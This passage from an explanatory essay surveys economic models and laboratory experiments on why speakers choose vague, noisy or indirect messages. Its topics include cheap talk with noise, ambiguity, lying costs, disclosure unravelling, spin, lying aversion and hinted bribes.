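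Lim and Wu tested this with 138 students in Hong Kong, who played a series of such games in fixed groups of three. Groups made the right decision 83.6 percent of the time in the game just described. In a harder version with three possible decisions, they were right 54.2 percent of the time, compared with a theoretical maximum of 63.5 percent and the 55 percent that a fixed cut-off would have given. People can evidently use such a language when the problem is simple enough.

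Lipman anticipated this kind of argument. Bob's rule is precise once you know what Alice said, and a word like "tall" seems vague even when height is the only thing that matters. Green and van Deemter's experiment in *The utility of vagueness* (2013) also fits Lipman's scepticism. They concluded that the benefits of vague terms come from other features that accompany vagueness, not from vagueness itself.

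### An unreliable messenger

Lipman's proof requires both sides to agree on which pair of strategies is best. When they disagree, randomness can change what the sender is willing to reveal. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) describes an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson in which the sender can communicate only by carrier pigeon. The state is A or B with equal probability, and the receiver chooses X, Y or Z. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

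| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Suppose first that the pigeon always arrives and that the sender releases it only in state A. The receiver then knows the state, and chooses X when the pigeon arrives and Z when it doesn't. But in state B the sender gets 0 from Z and would get 1 from X, so they would release the pigeon in that state too, and the receiver would learn nothing from its arrival. Since the two states are equally likely, the receiver expects 2 from Y and 1.5 from either X or Z, and chooses Y. On average the sender gets 1 and the receiver gets 2.

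Now suppose hunters shoot down half of all pigeons. The sender again releases one only in state A. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses X. If no pigeon arrives, the odds are two to one that the state is B rather than A with the pigeon shot down. The receiver then expects a payoff of 2 from Y, 2 from Z and 1 from X, and so is willing to choose Y.

This suits the sender in both states. In state B, the sender has no reason to release a pigeon, because silence leads to Y, their favourite outcome. In state A, releasing a pigeon gives the sender a 50% chance of a payoff of 2 instead of a certain 0. The sender's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

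The arrangement works only if at most half of the pigeons arrive. If 60 percent got through, silence would be stronger evidence of state B, so the receiver would expect 2.14 from Z and switch to it. The sender would then start releasing pigeons in state B, and the arrangement would fail. Noise helps here because it keeps the receiver from switching to Z after silence, so the sender in state B has no need to pretend the state is A.

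### Noise in the standard model

Blume and colleagues found the same effect in the standard model with uniform states and squared losses. With a bias of 0.1 and no noise, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, with a boundary at 0.3. If the channel loses one message in 126 and the receiver cannot tell a lost message from silence, three intervals are possible.

| State | Sender's message | Receiver's action |
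|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | Nothing | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | "Medium" | 0.18 |
| 0.32 to 1 | "High" | 0.66 |

If messages never got lost, silence would lead to an action of 0.02, the midpoint of the lowest interval. A sender at the boundary of 0.04 wants 0.14, so they would much rather say "medium" and get 0.18, as would many senders below them. With noise, silence might also mean that a message about a higher state got lost. Lost messages are rare, but so are states below 0.04, so this possibility raises the receiver's action to 0.10. The sender at the boundary is now equally far from both actions, and senders below them prefer to stay silent, which keeps the lowest interval in place.

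The receiver's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and the sender's falls by the same amount. The finer partition alone would have lowered the receiver's loss to 0.0280, but the missing messages raise it to 0.0285, and the receiver's inability to recognise them raises it further to 0.0300.

The gain is small, under 3 percent, even though losing one message in 126 is the best rate for this bias. In general, the best noise level reduces the receiver's average loss to b(1 − b)/3. An impartial mediator passing on messages could do no better. With the bias of 0.12 from the earlier example, the average loss is 0.0352 with or without noise.

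Noise helps more when the conflict would otherwise prevent any communication. At a bias of 1/4, where babbling is the only equilibrium without noise, losing one message in ten makes an equilibrium with two intervals possible and cuts the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.0625. For any bias between 1/4 and 1/2, every level of noise short of losing all messages allows an equilibrium that both sides prefer to babbling. When the bias is zero, noise can only do harm.

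Some laboratory evidence supports the mechanism. According to *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022), a 2021 experiment by Blume and others found that a mediator who garbles messages can give senders better incentives to report what they know, by distorting how receivers respond.

These benefits depend on noise that the sender cannot avoid. Kellner and Le Quement point out in *Modes of ambiguous communication* that a sender who could send clear messages would strictly prefer them to noisy ones. An adviser who could phone the client to check that a message had arrived would do so, and the arrangement would fail. Models of noisy talk may therefore be more useful for designing a channel than for explaining why people choose vague words.

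### Choosing the less clear message

Blume and Board's working paper *Intentional Vagueness* (2008, published in a journal in 2014) examines whether a sender would deliberately make communication worse when people can already interpret the same words differently. Kellner and colleagues recall a 1995 speech by Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, after which one newspaper reported doubts about a rate cut and another reported hints of one.

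In the main version of the model, the state is either 0 or 1, and the sender chooses a message anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver hears a noisy version of it, drawn from a bell curve centred on the sender's choice. The receiver's best action equals the probability that the state is 1. Sending 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 would make the two states easiest to tell apart. In any informative equilibrium, the sender sends 1 in state 1 but often sends something higher than 0 in state 0.

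Suppose the bias is 1/2, the state is 1 with probability 3/4, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1/2. In equilibrium, the sender's message in state 0 is 0.26. The sender wants an action of 1/2 in that state, and a message of 0 would too often lead to an action close to 0, so the sender moves towards the message for state 1. But if the receiver expected a message as high as 0.52, the sender would want to send a lower one, because the receiver would too often mistake 0.52 for the message for state 1.

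Here the sender could send a clearer message but prefers not to. This is closer to the ordinary idea of being vague on purpose than a partition equilibrium is, where the sender can't be more exact and still be believed. Blume and Board found that when the bias is small enough, the sender is as clear as the language allows. In equilibria where the sender is intentionally vague and that are stable after small disturbances, a larger bias makes the sender vaguer. The proof covers two states. With more states, each message affects how the receiver interprets the others, and the result need not hold.

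Noise can make communication possible. With a bias of 0.6 and no noise, a sender in state 0 prefers the receiver's action for state 1 to the action for state 0, so talk conveys nothing. With noise and a 3/4 probability that the state is 1, an informative equilibrium exists. The sender in state 0 can then choose a message slightly below 1, which lowers the receiver's action a little without revealing the state.

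### Words with unknown odds

A receiver in these models does not know what happened to a particular message, but does know the odds. Economists reserve the word *ambiguity* for uncertainty without known odds. The usual example is an Ellsberg urn, which contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people dislike betting on such an urn. One common model of this dislike, called max-min, assumes people judge each option by its worst case across all the proportions they consider possible.

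Lipman's proof does not cover such people because it treats the value of a random choice as the average of the values of the actions it mixes. Suppose someone must choose between two actions and knows only that the first is right with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Either action could be wrong as much as 70 percent of the time, but tossing a coin between them is wrong 50 percent of the time whatever the true odds are, so the coin toss has a better worst case than either action.

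Kellner and Le Quement also report a stronger result from their earlier work. For every informative equilibrium of the standard model, another equilibrium with deliberately ambiguous messages gives both sides a higher expected payoff.

A simple case shows part of the reasoning. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the sender says "low" whenever it is below 50. Above 50, the sender uses two made-up words, one for 50 to 86 and the other for 86 to 100. The sender decides which word has which meaning by privately drawing a ball from an Ellsberg urn, which holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A receiver who thinks red and blue are equally likely learns only that the state is above 50, and guesses 75.

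A max-min receiver guesses higher. Suppose they lose one point for every point the guess is off. If the word means 86 to 100, a guess of 75 is off by 18 on average, and if it means 50 to 86, by about 10. A guess of 80 is off by 13 on average either way, so the receiver chooses it. Both words lead to the same guess, so the sender has no reason to ignore the urn and choose the word themselves.

Guessing higher than the average would be a mistake on its own, but it can help when the sender has an upward bias. In the earlier example, the fund adviser had a bias of 0.12, and the boundary between "low" and "high" was 0.26. If the client always invested 0.05 more than the midpoint of the range after "high", that message would overshoot the preferred investment of an adviser near the boundary by more. The adviser would then find "high" less attractive, and the boundary would rise to 0.31. The two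 ranges would be more equal, so the client would learn more. The client's average loss would fall from 0.035 to 0.032 and the adviser's from 0.050 to 0.038.

An ordinary client cannot credibly promise to invest more than the midpoint, because once the adviser has said "high", the midpoint is the better investment. But a client hedging against unknown odds will invest more than the midpoint without a promise. This is why Kellner and Le Quement describe ambiguity as a commitment device for the receiver.

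Kellner and colleagues tested whether receivers hedge in this way, with 119 students in Mannheim and Düsseldorf. A computer acted as the sender and followed the rule just described, with a cut-off of 54, 64, 86 or 96 in different rounds. Some students faced an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls, and others knew that it held 50 of each. A fully max-min receiver would guess 66.1, 70, 80 and 83.9 for the four cut-offs, while one who considered both colours equally likely would guess 75 every time.

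The students' guesses did shift towards the cut-off. But people also tend to drift towards any number they have just seen, so the researchers controlled for this with similar tasks in which the cut-off was irrelevant. They focused on the 48 percent of students who handled simple probability problems reliably. Among those who also disliked ambiguity and faced the unknown urn, raising the cut-off by 10 points raised the guess by about 1.3 points, whereas max-min predicts a rise of 3.5 to 4.2 points.

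Kellner and colleagues interpret this as hedging, partly because the effect was not statistically significant among similar students who knew the odds. But the estimate for that group was 1.0 points, with a standard error of 0.8, and the two estimates are too close to show that unknown odds made a difference. Because the sender was a computer, the experiment also could not test whether human senders would use ambiguity, or reveal more because of it.

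### Giving people the option to be vague

Speakers rarely have a mediator or an Ellsberg urn, and more often can just choose between exact and inexact words. Wood (2022), in *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, compared two versions of a laboratory game between a biased sender and a receiver. Senders could use only precise messages in one version, and both precise and imprecise messages in the other. When senders had both kinds, their messages were more accurate overall and receivers trusted them more.

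Standard theory would not predict that vague messages increase communication, because a sender can already use exact numbers as a code for ranges. Wood estimated a model in which players reason imperfectly and found that vague messages do increase communication between them, especially if some senders are moderately honest. These senders might give a range to avoid an outright lie, and the range would still convey some of the truth.

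## Why a sender blurs the truth instead of lying or staying silent

Wood's explanation assumes that lying carries a penalty for some senders, but in pure cheap talk it carries none. The penalty can be guilt or the threat of a fine. Silence can also hurt a sender who could have proved the facts.

### How a cost of lying inflates claims

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik adds a penalty for lying to the standard model. In the main example, a sender who knows that the state is θ but claims that it is m loses k(m − θ)², on top of the usual loss from the receiver's action. A larger k means a larger penalty for the same lie. The penalty could come from random audits, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying.

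In the fund adviser example, with a bias of 0.12 and k equal to 1, the cost stops the earlier spiral of exaggeration and correction. When the right investment is $20,000, the adviser says about $26,000, and the client corrects for the exaggeration and invests $20,000.

The exaggeration stops growing when one more step costs as much as it gains. The client's investment is b below what the adviser wants, so raising it by a small amount is worth 2b times that amount to the adviser. Raising the claim by the same amount costs 2k times the existing exaggeration. The two are equal when the exaggeration is b/k, which is 0.12 here, or $6,000. In the lowest states the adviser exaggerates less, and the exact rule is

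m − θ = (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b))

The client isn't fooled, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. But the adviser can't stop, because a client who heard an honest "$20,000" would assume it was exaggerated as usual and invest only about $14,200. Kartik calls this *inflated language*.

Because the scale ends at $50,000, the adviser has less room to exaggerate when the right investment is high. In the example, every adviser who knows that the right investment is above about $41,700 claims $50,000, and the client invests the average for that group, about $45,900. Some pooling at the top occurs however heavily lying is penalized, although the group shrinks as k grows. When k is close to zero, senders in almost every state make the highest possible claim.

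Both the client and the adviser are better off when lying has a cost. The client's average loss falls from 0.035 in the partition equilibrium to 0.0004, and the adviser's falls from 0.050 to 0.027, even counting the cost of lying. Such a cost can also make talk informative where it otherwise couldn't be. With a bias of 0.30, cheap talk conveys nothing, but with any k above 0.05, senders in the lowest states reveal their state.

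### Why a true range can cost less than a lie

Kartik also considers senders who can give a range instead of an exact figure, and suggests measuring how false a range is by the distance from the true state to the nearest value in it. A range that includes the truth then carries no penalty for lying. If the right investment is $20,000, "$30,000" is a lie, but "between $20,000 and $40,000" is true, even though its midpoint is also $30,000.

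But the range helps the adviser only if the client takes it to mean something like its midpoint. In the equilibrium Kartik constructs, the receiver responds to a range as if the sender had claimed its lowest value. "Between $20,000 and $40,000" would therefore get the adviser the same $14,200 as "$20,000". A true range would let the adviser avoid lying, but the adviser still does better to exaggerate as usual.

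When the law punishes lying, a sender may be vague as well as lie. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2019) models a seller who advises buyers on how well a product suits them. The seller secretly chooses how far to tilt the advice in the product's favour, and openly chooses how vague to make it. Misled buyers complain, and an authority then surveys a sample of customers. The authority presumes that the seller is innocent, fines the seller only if the evidence of a tilt is strong enough, and sets a larger fine for a larger estimated tilt.

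Imprecise advice makes a conviction less likely, but it raises the fine for a seller who is convicted. The expected fine is therefore lowest at some middle level of imprecision. In equilibrium, a seller who biases the advice more also makes it vaguer. Advice becomes more biased and less precise if the authority demands stronger proof or if a larger share of buyers is credulous. Demanding weaker proof would discourage misleading advice, but the authority would then fine honest sellers more often.

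### Why silence gives the sender away

Now suppose the sender can prove the facts and cannot lie. For example, a seller has a product whose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, and can either show the buyer a certificate of its quality or withhold it. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect an average quality of 2.5. A seller with quality 4 would do better to show the certificate and get 4. Silence could then come only from qualities 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so a seller with quality 3 would show the certificate too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a seller with quality 2 would also disclose. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has quality 1. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process *unravelling*.

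Vague statements unravel in the same way. Suppose a seller can also choose to prove only that the quality is "at least 2". If buyers took this to mean the average of 2, 3 and 4, they would pay 3. A seller with quality 4 would get more by proving the exact figure, so "at least 2" could mean only 2 or 3, and buyers would pay 2.5. A seller with quality 3 would then prove the exact figure too. A sceptical buyer therefore reads "at least 2" as 2, and the seller gains nothing by being vague.

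The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the information, because a seller who knows nothing will also be silent. Proof must also be cheap. If showing the certificate cost 0.6, a seller with quality 2 would stay silent, since buyers would pay 1.5 for an uncertified product and disclosure would leave the seller only 1.4.

Finally, every buyer has to be sceptical. Suppose a fraction n of buyers are naive and take any statement to mean the average of the qualities it allows. After "at least 2", naive buyers pay 3 and sceptical buyers pay 2, so a seller with quality 2 gets 2 + n on average. Sceptical buyers pay as much as they would after an exact statement, so the vague one earns more however small n is. Silence would earn this seller less than the vague statement, because naive buyers would pay 2.5 and sceptical buyers only 1.

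### Who is fooled when nobody can lie

A college that ranks tenth will probably call itself a "top 10 college", which is true and sounds better. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested whether such statements mislead people in a laboratory game with 158 participants in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and a receiver tried to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

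The senders could not lie. In the flexible version of the game (80 participants), they could stay silent or give any range that included the number. In the precise version (78 participants), they could only stay silent or give the exact number.

If some receivers are naive, a sender's best range runs from the true number up to 5. Senders largely worked this out. Those who saw a 3 most often said "3 to 5", and those who saw a 4 said "4 to 5". Those who saw a 2 most often stayed silent in the first five rounds but later switched to "2 to 5". Only senders who saw a 1 departed from the prediction throughout, staying silent more often than they said "1 to 5".

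The receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range, where a sceptic should guess, and in the middle. After a range or silence, the average guess was about 25 percent of the way up from the lowest possible number to the highest, while the true number was only 13 percent of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classified 34 of the 79 receivers as naive, meaning that they guessed the exact midpoint in at least 15 percent of the rounds in which they did not see an exact number. With experience, the receivers' average guess fell from 32 percent of the way up in the first five rounds to 19 percent in the last five, which was still too high.

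When ranges are banned, some senders stay silent instead, which also misleads naive receivers. Senders disclosed something 75 percent of the time when ranges were allowed and 51.5 percent of the time when they were banned. Under the ban, senders with a 0 or a 1 hardly ever disclosed anything. The theory still predicts smaller errors without ranges. If 43 percent of receivers are naive, as in this experiment, the predicted average squared error is 0.66 without ranges and 0.99 with them.

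The data support this for naive receivers, whose guesses were about a quarter of a point closer to the truth in the precise version. Across all receivers, the improvement was only 0.06 points and not statistically significant. It rose to a significant 0.16 points when the researchers excluded the 30 percent of rounds in which senders had not followed the predicted strategy, but they decided on this exclusion after seeing the overall result. The case for requiring precision is therefore much stronger for naive receivers, who are the most easily misled, than for receivers in general.

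Some institutions already impose such a requirement. Germany's main consumer-testing organisation, Stiftung Warentest, gives each product both an exact mark and a verdict such as "very good". Firms may not advertise the verdict without the mark.

These senders could not lie, so conscience cannot explain why they gave ranges instead of lying. Those with low numbers gained by giving ranges, which some receivers misread.

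### A true answer with nobody to fool

Researchers can study conscience separately by removing the receiver whose mistakes make vagueness profitable. In *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) asked 231 students at Washington University in St. Louis to look privately at a random number from 1 to 10 and report it. The students earned 50 cents for each point they reported, whether or not the report was true, and nobody had to guess the number.

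Each student did this twice, with a new number each time. In one task they could report only one number, and in the other they could report several, with a computer picking one at random to determine the payment. A student who saw 3 would earn $1.50 by reporting it and $5 by falsely reporting 10. When several numbers were allowed, the most profitable report that included the truth was "3, 8, 9 or 10", worth $3.75 on average.

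For 97 of the students, the researchers knew the true numbers but could not link them to anyone's name. Of these, 42 (43 percent) lied when they had to report a single number, and 30 (31 percent) lied when they could report several. Sixteen lied only in the single-number task, and four lied only in the other. Almost all of the sixteen had falsely claimed a 10, the most profitable report in either task. When they could be vague, they gave up about 58 cents on average to make a report that included the truth.

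This is good evidence that a vague true statement troubles people's consciences less than a lie. But the students had a narrow idea of honesty. When they could report several numbers, 67 of the 97 included the true one. Of these 67, 37 either chose the most profitable truthful report or added a 10 to the number they had seen, while only 16 gave a single number below 10. As a result, the average report rose from 7.6 to 8.1, even though fewer students lied.

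Wanting to look honest also mattered. Students gave vague reports 75 percent of the time when the researchers could link their answers to them, and about 50 percent of the time when they were anonymous. The identifiable students' vague reports also contained more numbers and were more often unbroken ranges. A range such as "3 to 10" looks less calculated than "3 or 10", which is an obvious way to make money without lying.

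### Vague messages about a shared project

Most senders outside the laboratory are tempted to lie and have a listener to influence. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, studied this situation with 96 participants at Tilburg University, who played 21 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, a leader decided whether to contribute to a shared project, and a follower saw that decision before making their own. The project's value was equally likely to be low, intermediate or high, and only the leader knew which.

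| Value of the project | Points each if both contribute | Points each if neither does | Points if only you contribute | Points if only the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| High | 180 | 40 | 60 | 160 |

The intermediate value is inconvenient for the leader because a follower who knows the value can earn more by letting the leader contribute alone (100 points) than by also contributing (90 points). But a follower who knows only that the value is either intermediate or high, with equal odds, expects 135 points from contributing and 130 from holding back, and therefore contributes.

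Suppose the value is intermediate and the leader has to name an exact value. If the leader falsely says "high", both players contribute and the leader earns 90 points. If the leader honestly says "intermediate", neither contributes and the leader earns 40, so lying gains the leader 50 points. The leader can also earn 90 points without lying by saying "intermediate or high", but only if leaders also say this when the value is high. Otherwise a follower can work out that it means "intermediate".

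A third of the participants played without messages, a third with exact messages only, and a third with a choice of exact messages, vague ones or a blank. When the value was intermediate, leaders sent these messages:

| Leader's message | Exact messages only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A false exact value | 72% | 32% |
| A vague or blank message | not available | 40% |

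Vague messages thus replaced lies, and the share of plainly honest messages did not change. Some of the shift might reflect leaders choosing carelessly from a longer list. But they still named the exact value 78 percent of the time when it was high, so most were choosing with some care.

Leaders tended to say "high" when the value was high, so followers could have inferred that "intermediate or high" probably meant intermediate. Leaders contributed and said "intermediate or high" in 15 rounds, and the value was high in only two of them. Followers contributed in about 71 percent of these cases, even though they would have earned more on average by not contributing. They contributed 79 percent of the time after a blank message and 87 percent after "high".

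When vague messages were available, however, followers seem to have copied what the leader did and largely ignored what the leader said, rather than simply being fooled by the vague wording. They also contributed 74 percent of the time after a contributing leader openly said "intermediate", compared with 32.5 percent when only exact messages were available. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why senders choose vagueness than about how it affects receivers.

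### Choosing words over numbers

These experiments represent vagueness with sets of numbers, but Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) also studied ordinary words in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*. In their first study, 500 senders recruited online saw a picture of the share of red balls in a box, and receivers guessed the chance of drawing a red one. About half of the senders wrote down a percentage and picked a phrase such as "probable", then said which they would rather send. The other half chose between a percentage and a range ten points wide. Depending on the round, senders earned more if the receiver's guess was accurate, high or low.

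The second study used 145 academic researchers as senders and 66 government policymakers as receivers. The researchers described a policy's effect, as reported in a published study, either in percentage points or with a phrase such as "very large". Some researchers earned more if the policymaker's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

| Choice | Sender gains from accuracy | Sender gains from a high guess | Sender gains from a low guess |
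|---|---|---|---|
| Words over a number (online senders) | 14% | 35% | 40% |
| A range over a number (online senders) | 22% | 51% | 54% |
| Words over a number (researchers) | 13% | 41% | not tested |

An incentive to persuade made online senders 25 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers, and researchers 29 points more likely. It also made senders 30 points more likely to choose ranges. Since a range is still made of numbers, this suggests that imprecision itself appealed to them.

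Most senders were reluctant to falsify a number. Even when online senders gained from a high guess, the median percentage they wrote was exactly right, although a tenth of them overstated it by 52 points or more. They exaggerated more with words. Thaler and colleagues later asked the senders what percentage each phrase stood for. Among senders who chose words when they gained from a high guess, the median phrase overstated the truth by 15 points. The senders who were researchers behaved similarly. An incentive to persuade made their numbers 13 percent larger and the effects their words stood for 49 percent larger. They also used words more often when the true effect was small.

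Receivers were worse off with words. The table shows how far the online receivers' guesses were from the truth on average, in percentage points.

| Message | Sender gains from accuracy | Sender gains from persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2.5 | 12.9 |
| Words | 8.7 | 26.1 |

Some of the extra error arises because words are harder to interpret even when the sender wants to be understood. But the gap between words and numbers doubled when senders wanted to persuade. Part of that increase may have arisen because senders preferred words when they had bad news, although the researchers limited this problem by choosing the format at random for half of the messages. Telling receivers about the sender's incentive removed only about a fifth of the persuasion effect. The policymakers, who did not know their researcher's incentives, gave estimates 22 percent higher when that researcher wanted to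 persuade them.

### Conscience against deception

A sender may say "probable" instead of a false "90 percent" because they feel better about saying it or because they expect it to work better. Senders who care only about influencing naive receivers should choose whichever message they expect to be most persuasive. If conscience matters too, some should choose a true but misleading message even when they expect a lie to be more effective. Another possible motive, having a defence if a listener might punish a plain lie, needs separate treatment.

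Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, compared these predictions in three experiments with 3,615 participants. The state was either red or blue. Receivers wanted to name the correct colour, while senders always wanted them to choose red. When the state was blue, each sender could either tell the truth or use one kind of deception. Depending on the sender, this was lying directly, pretending not to know, telling a partial truth or staying silent. Because each sender had only one way to deceive, the researchers could see how acceptable each one was on its own.

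Fewer senders were willing to deceive with a direct lie than with a partial truth or silence. But senders expected a direct lie to be at least as likely to make the receiver choose red, and receivers did find direct lies the most convincing. So a belief that evasion works better cannot explain why senders preferred it.

Senders preferred evading to lying partly because of how they would look. In one experiment, when senders knew that the receiver would later learn what they had done, the difference between lying and evading became much smaller. But they were still more willing to tell a partial truth than a direct lie, so appearances were not the whole reason.

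Alempaki and colleagues also considered whether senders prefer evasion because it is less likely to harm the receiver, but a comparison of two kinds of evasion suggests this is not the full explanation. Receivers found partial truths more persuasive than claims of ignorance, so senders worried about harm should have been more willing to feign ignorance. After the researchers accounted for individual differences, senders were instead more willing to tell partial truths, which, unlike feigned ignorance, are not lies.

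Evasion left senders with a clear conscience, but it sometimes did receivers more material harm than direct lying. The researchers found this by combining the senders' choices with the receivers' responses. Each evasive message was less convincing than a lie, but more people were willing to evade than to lie.

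## Vagueness when a plain statement would bring a costly response

A driver facing a traffic ticket tells the officer that maybe it would be best to take care of it here. The driver probably hints at a bribe instead of offering one openly because some officers would take the money, others would make an arrest, and the driver can't tell which kind this one is. A dislike of lying can't explain the hint, since "I'll give you $20 to let me go" would have been both truthful and clearer.

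In most of the models so far, the sender could predict how the receiver would respond to each message. Here the sender is unsure what kind of receiver is listening, and one kind would punish a plain statement.

### The driver and the officer

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, built a simple model of this situation. Suppose the ticket costs the driver 100, a bribe costs 20 and an arrest for bribery costs 1,000, and half of all officers are honest. Suppose also, for now, that every corrupt officer understands a hint and no honest officer arrests a driver for hinting.

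| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Offers money plainly | 20 | 1,000 | 510 |
| Hints | 20 | 100 | 60 |

Hinting at a bribe is the best choice because a corrupt officer will respond as if it had been offered openly, while an honest one will respond as if nothing had been said. The honest officer may understand the hint but could not prove in court that it was a bribe.

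Hinting pays only if the two kinds of officer respond differently. If every officer, honest or corrupt, acted on half of all hints, a hint would cost the driver 305 on average, which is worse than saying nothing. More generally, if both kinds act on a remark with probability p, the average cost is 510p + 100(1 − p). This is a straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end, and the driver should either stay silent or make a plain offer. With these costs, a plain offer beats silence if fewer than about 8 percent of officers are honest. The formula for this threshold is

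(ticket − bribe) / (arrest − bribe)

In an example from *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010), a corrupt officer takes the money once they are 80 percent sure that the driver is offering a bribe, while an honest one makes an arrest only when 99 percent sure. The driver should therefore choose words that leave the officer between 80 and 99 percent sure. An honest officer has good reason to be more cautious, because innocent drivers sometimes make similar remarks and an arrest that fails in court can lead to a lawsuit.

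But corrupt officers may also fear that the driver is part of a sting operation. If that made them more cautious than honest officers, some hints would get the driver arrested by an honest officer and ticketed by a corrupt one. Such a hint would cost the driver 550 on average, even more than a plain offer.

### When it pays to be blunt

Real hints are easy to miss. Suppose that only 2 percent of officers are honest and that corrupt officers miss half of all hints. A plain offer now costs 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 1,000, or 39.6 on average. A hint costs 60 on average with a corrupt officer, because the driver still gets the ticket half the time, and 100 with an honest one. The overall average for a hint is 60.8, so the driver does better with a plain offer.

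A plain offer costs the driver 900 more than a hint if the officer is honest, and a missed hint costs 80 more than a plain offer if the officer is corrupt. If corrupt officers miss half of all hints, hinting has the lower expected cost only when more than about 4.3 percent of officers are honest. A plain statement is therefore rational when few listeners would punish it, when the punishment is mild, or when a misunderstanding would do a lot of harm.

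A driver can also start vaguely and gradually become clearer. Pinker and colleagues imagine a driver who apologises, expresses admiration for the police, asks about donating to a police charity and only then suggests avoiding the paperwork. At each step the driver can watch how the officer reacts and stop if going further looks dangerous.

Making the plain offer in this model is a crime, and the words can serve as evidence, so the offer is not pure cheap talk. The hint is closer to cheap talk because nobody can verify what the driver meant by it. The driver chooses the hint for that reason, whereas being unable to prove a claim was a handicap for the fund adviser.

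### Do people hint for this reason?

Lee and Pinker asked Harvard students to imagine being stopped by police in a fictional country where bribery is common. The students saw different costs and different shares of honest officers, and divided 100 points among four things they might say, from a plain offer of "a fifty" to the vaguest option, "I've really learned my lesson." The 23 students in the analysis preferred vaguer wording when more officers were honest and plainer wording when the ticket was expensive compared with the bribe. They also thought a corrupt officer would be more likely to accept a hint than an honest one would be to arrest them for it, as the model requires.

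Many students still preferred to be somewhat vague when all the officers were corrupt, even though a plain offer was then the cheapest choice. Lee and Pinker suggest that openly treating an officer as someone who takes bribes is embarrassing even when it is safe.

The same idea could explain hints when nobody risks arrest. A diner who openly offers a head waiter money for a table will get either the table or an awkward refusal. Lee and Pinker draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who distinguishes relationships based on sharing, on authority and on equal exchange. The head waiter has authority over the tables, and the bribe treats a table as something to trade. A hint lets a willing waiter accept the trade and an unwilling one ignore it without awkwardness.

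A study by Lee and Pinker counts against another explanation, that hints are just an extreme form of politeness. They asked 114 people online to choose the most likely wording for different requests. Most chose an indirect wording for a sexual proposition (91 percent), a threat (86 percent) and a bribe (58 percent). Only 21 to 34 percent did so when an employee needed help with some work, depending on how large the favour was and whom the employee was asking. People expected a large request to a distant boss to be more deferential, but still direct. The employee's request was about as great an imposition as the others, but the others were requests that the listener might either welcome or find offensive.

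These studies all asked people to imagine a conversation. Massenkoff and colleagues, in *What happens in vagueness* (2025), instead had people play an economic game in which a schemer and an accomplice could work together to take money from a third player. In the first experiment, schemers were more likely to send the message "Some things are better left unsaid" when another player, the cop, was watching. In the second, schemers wrote their own messages, which were vaguer when the cop was watching. In both experiments, the vague messages were effective at recruiting the accomplice.

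This is more direct evidence for the model because the researchers varied whether the cop was watching and observed what schemers sent. But the experiment probably makes hints look more reliable than they usually are. The game is built around one crooked deal, so an accomplice has an obvious way to interpret a strange remark. A hint is harder for a real police officer to recognize, because many people who make remarks about paperwork only want to get home.

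### If everyone sees through the hint

Few adults would miss the sexual proposition in an invitation to come up and see someone's etchings. If the listener will almost certainly understand a hint, and no court is involved, it is not obvious what the speaker gains by hinting.

The reply from Lee and Pinker depends on *common knowledge*. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked. When the boy says so aloud, everyone learns that everyone else has seen it too, and they can no longer pretend otherwise.

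Suppose a woman declines a man's invitation to see his etchings. She knows what he meant, and he knows that she turned him down. But she may wonder whether he took the hint, and he may wonder whether she thinks he missed it. If each further step in this reasoning is 90 percent certain, the chain is 81 percent certain after two steps and 66 percent after four. This doubt lets them both act as if nothing had happened. If they acted that way after a plain proposition, each would know that the other was pretending.

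The same reply applies to some cases in which part of the message is impossible to deny. *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation* (Pinker, 2011) gives the example of a superior who makes requests indirectly. Both people know who is in charge, but as long as neither has to acknowledge it, they can behave like friends.

Lee and Pinker tested the idea by asking 31 students how certain the people in a story would be about what the speaker meant. All but one thought an officer would be 100 percent certain about a plainly worded bribe. For a thinly veiled one, the most common answer was 99 percent. Lee and Pinker take this as a sign that people see a difference in kind between a plain statement and even the most obvious hint. However, the answer sheet offered 99 percent and 100 percent as separate choices, which probably encouraged students to distinguish them.

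The students also judged several further steps, such as whether the driver knew that the officer had understood. For hints, the estimated certainty fell with each step. Some of that decline came from the method, because Lee and Pinker multiplied the answers together, which lowers the result whenever an answer is below 100 percent. The contrast with a plain bribe is more convincing, since those estimates stayed close to 100 percent at every step.

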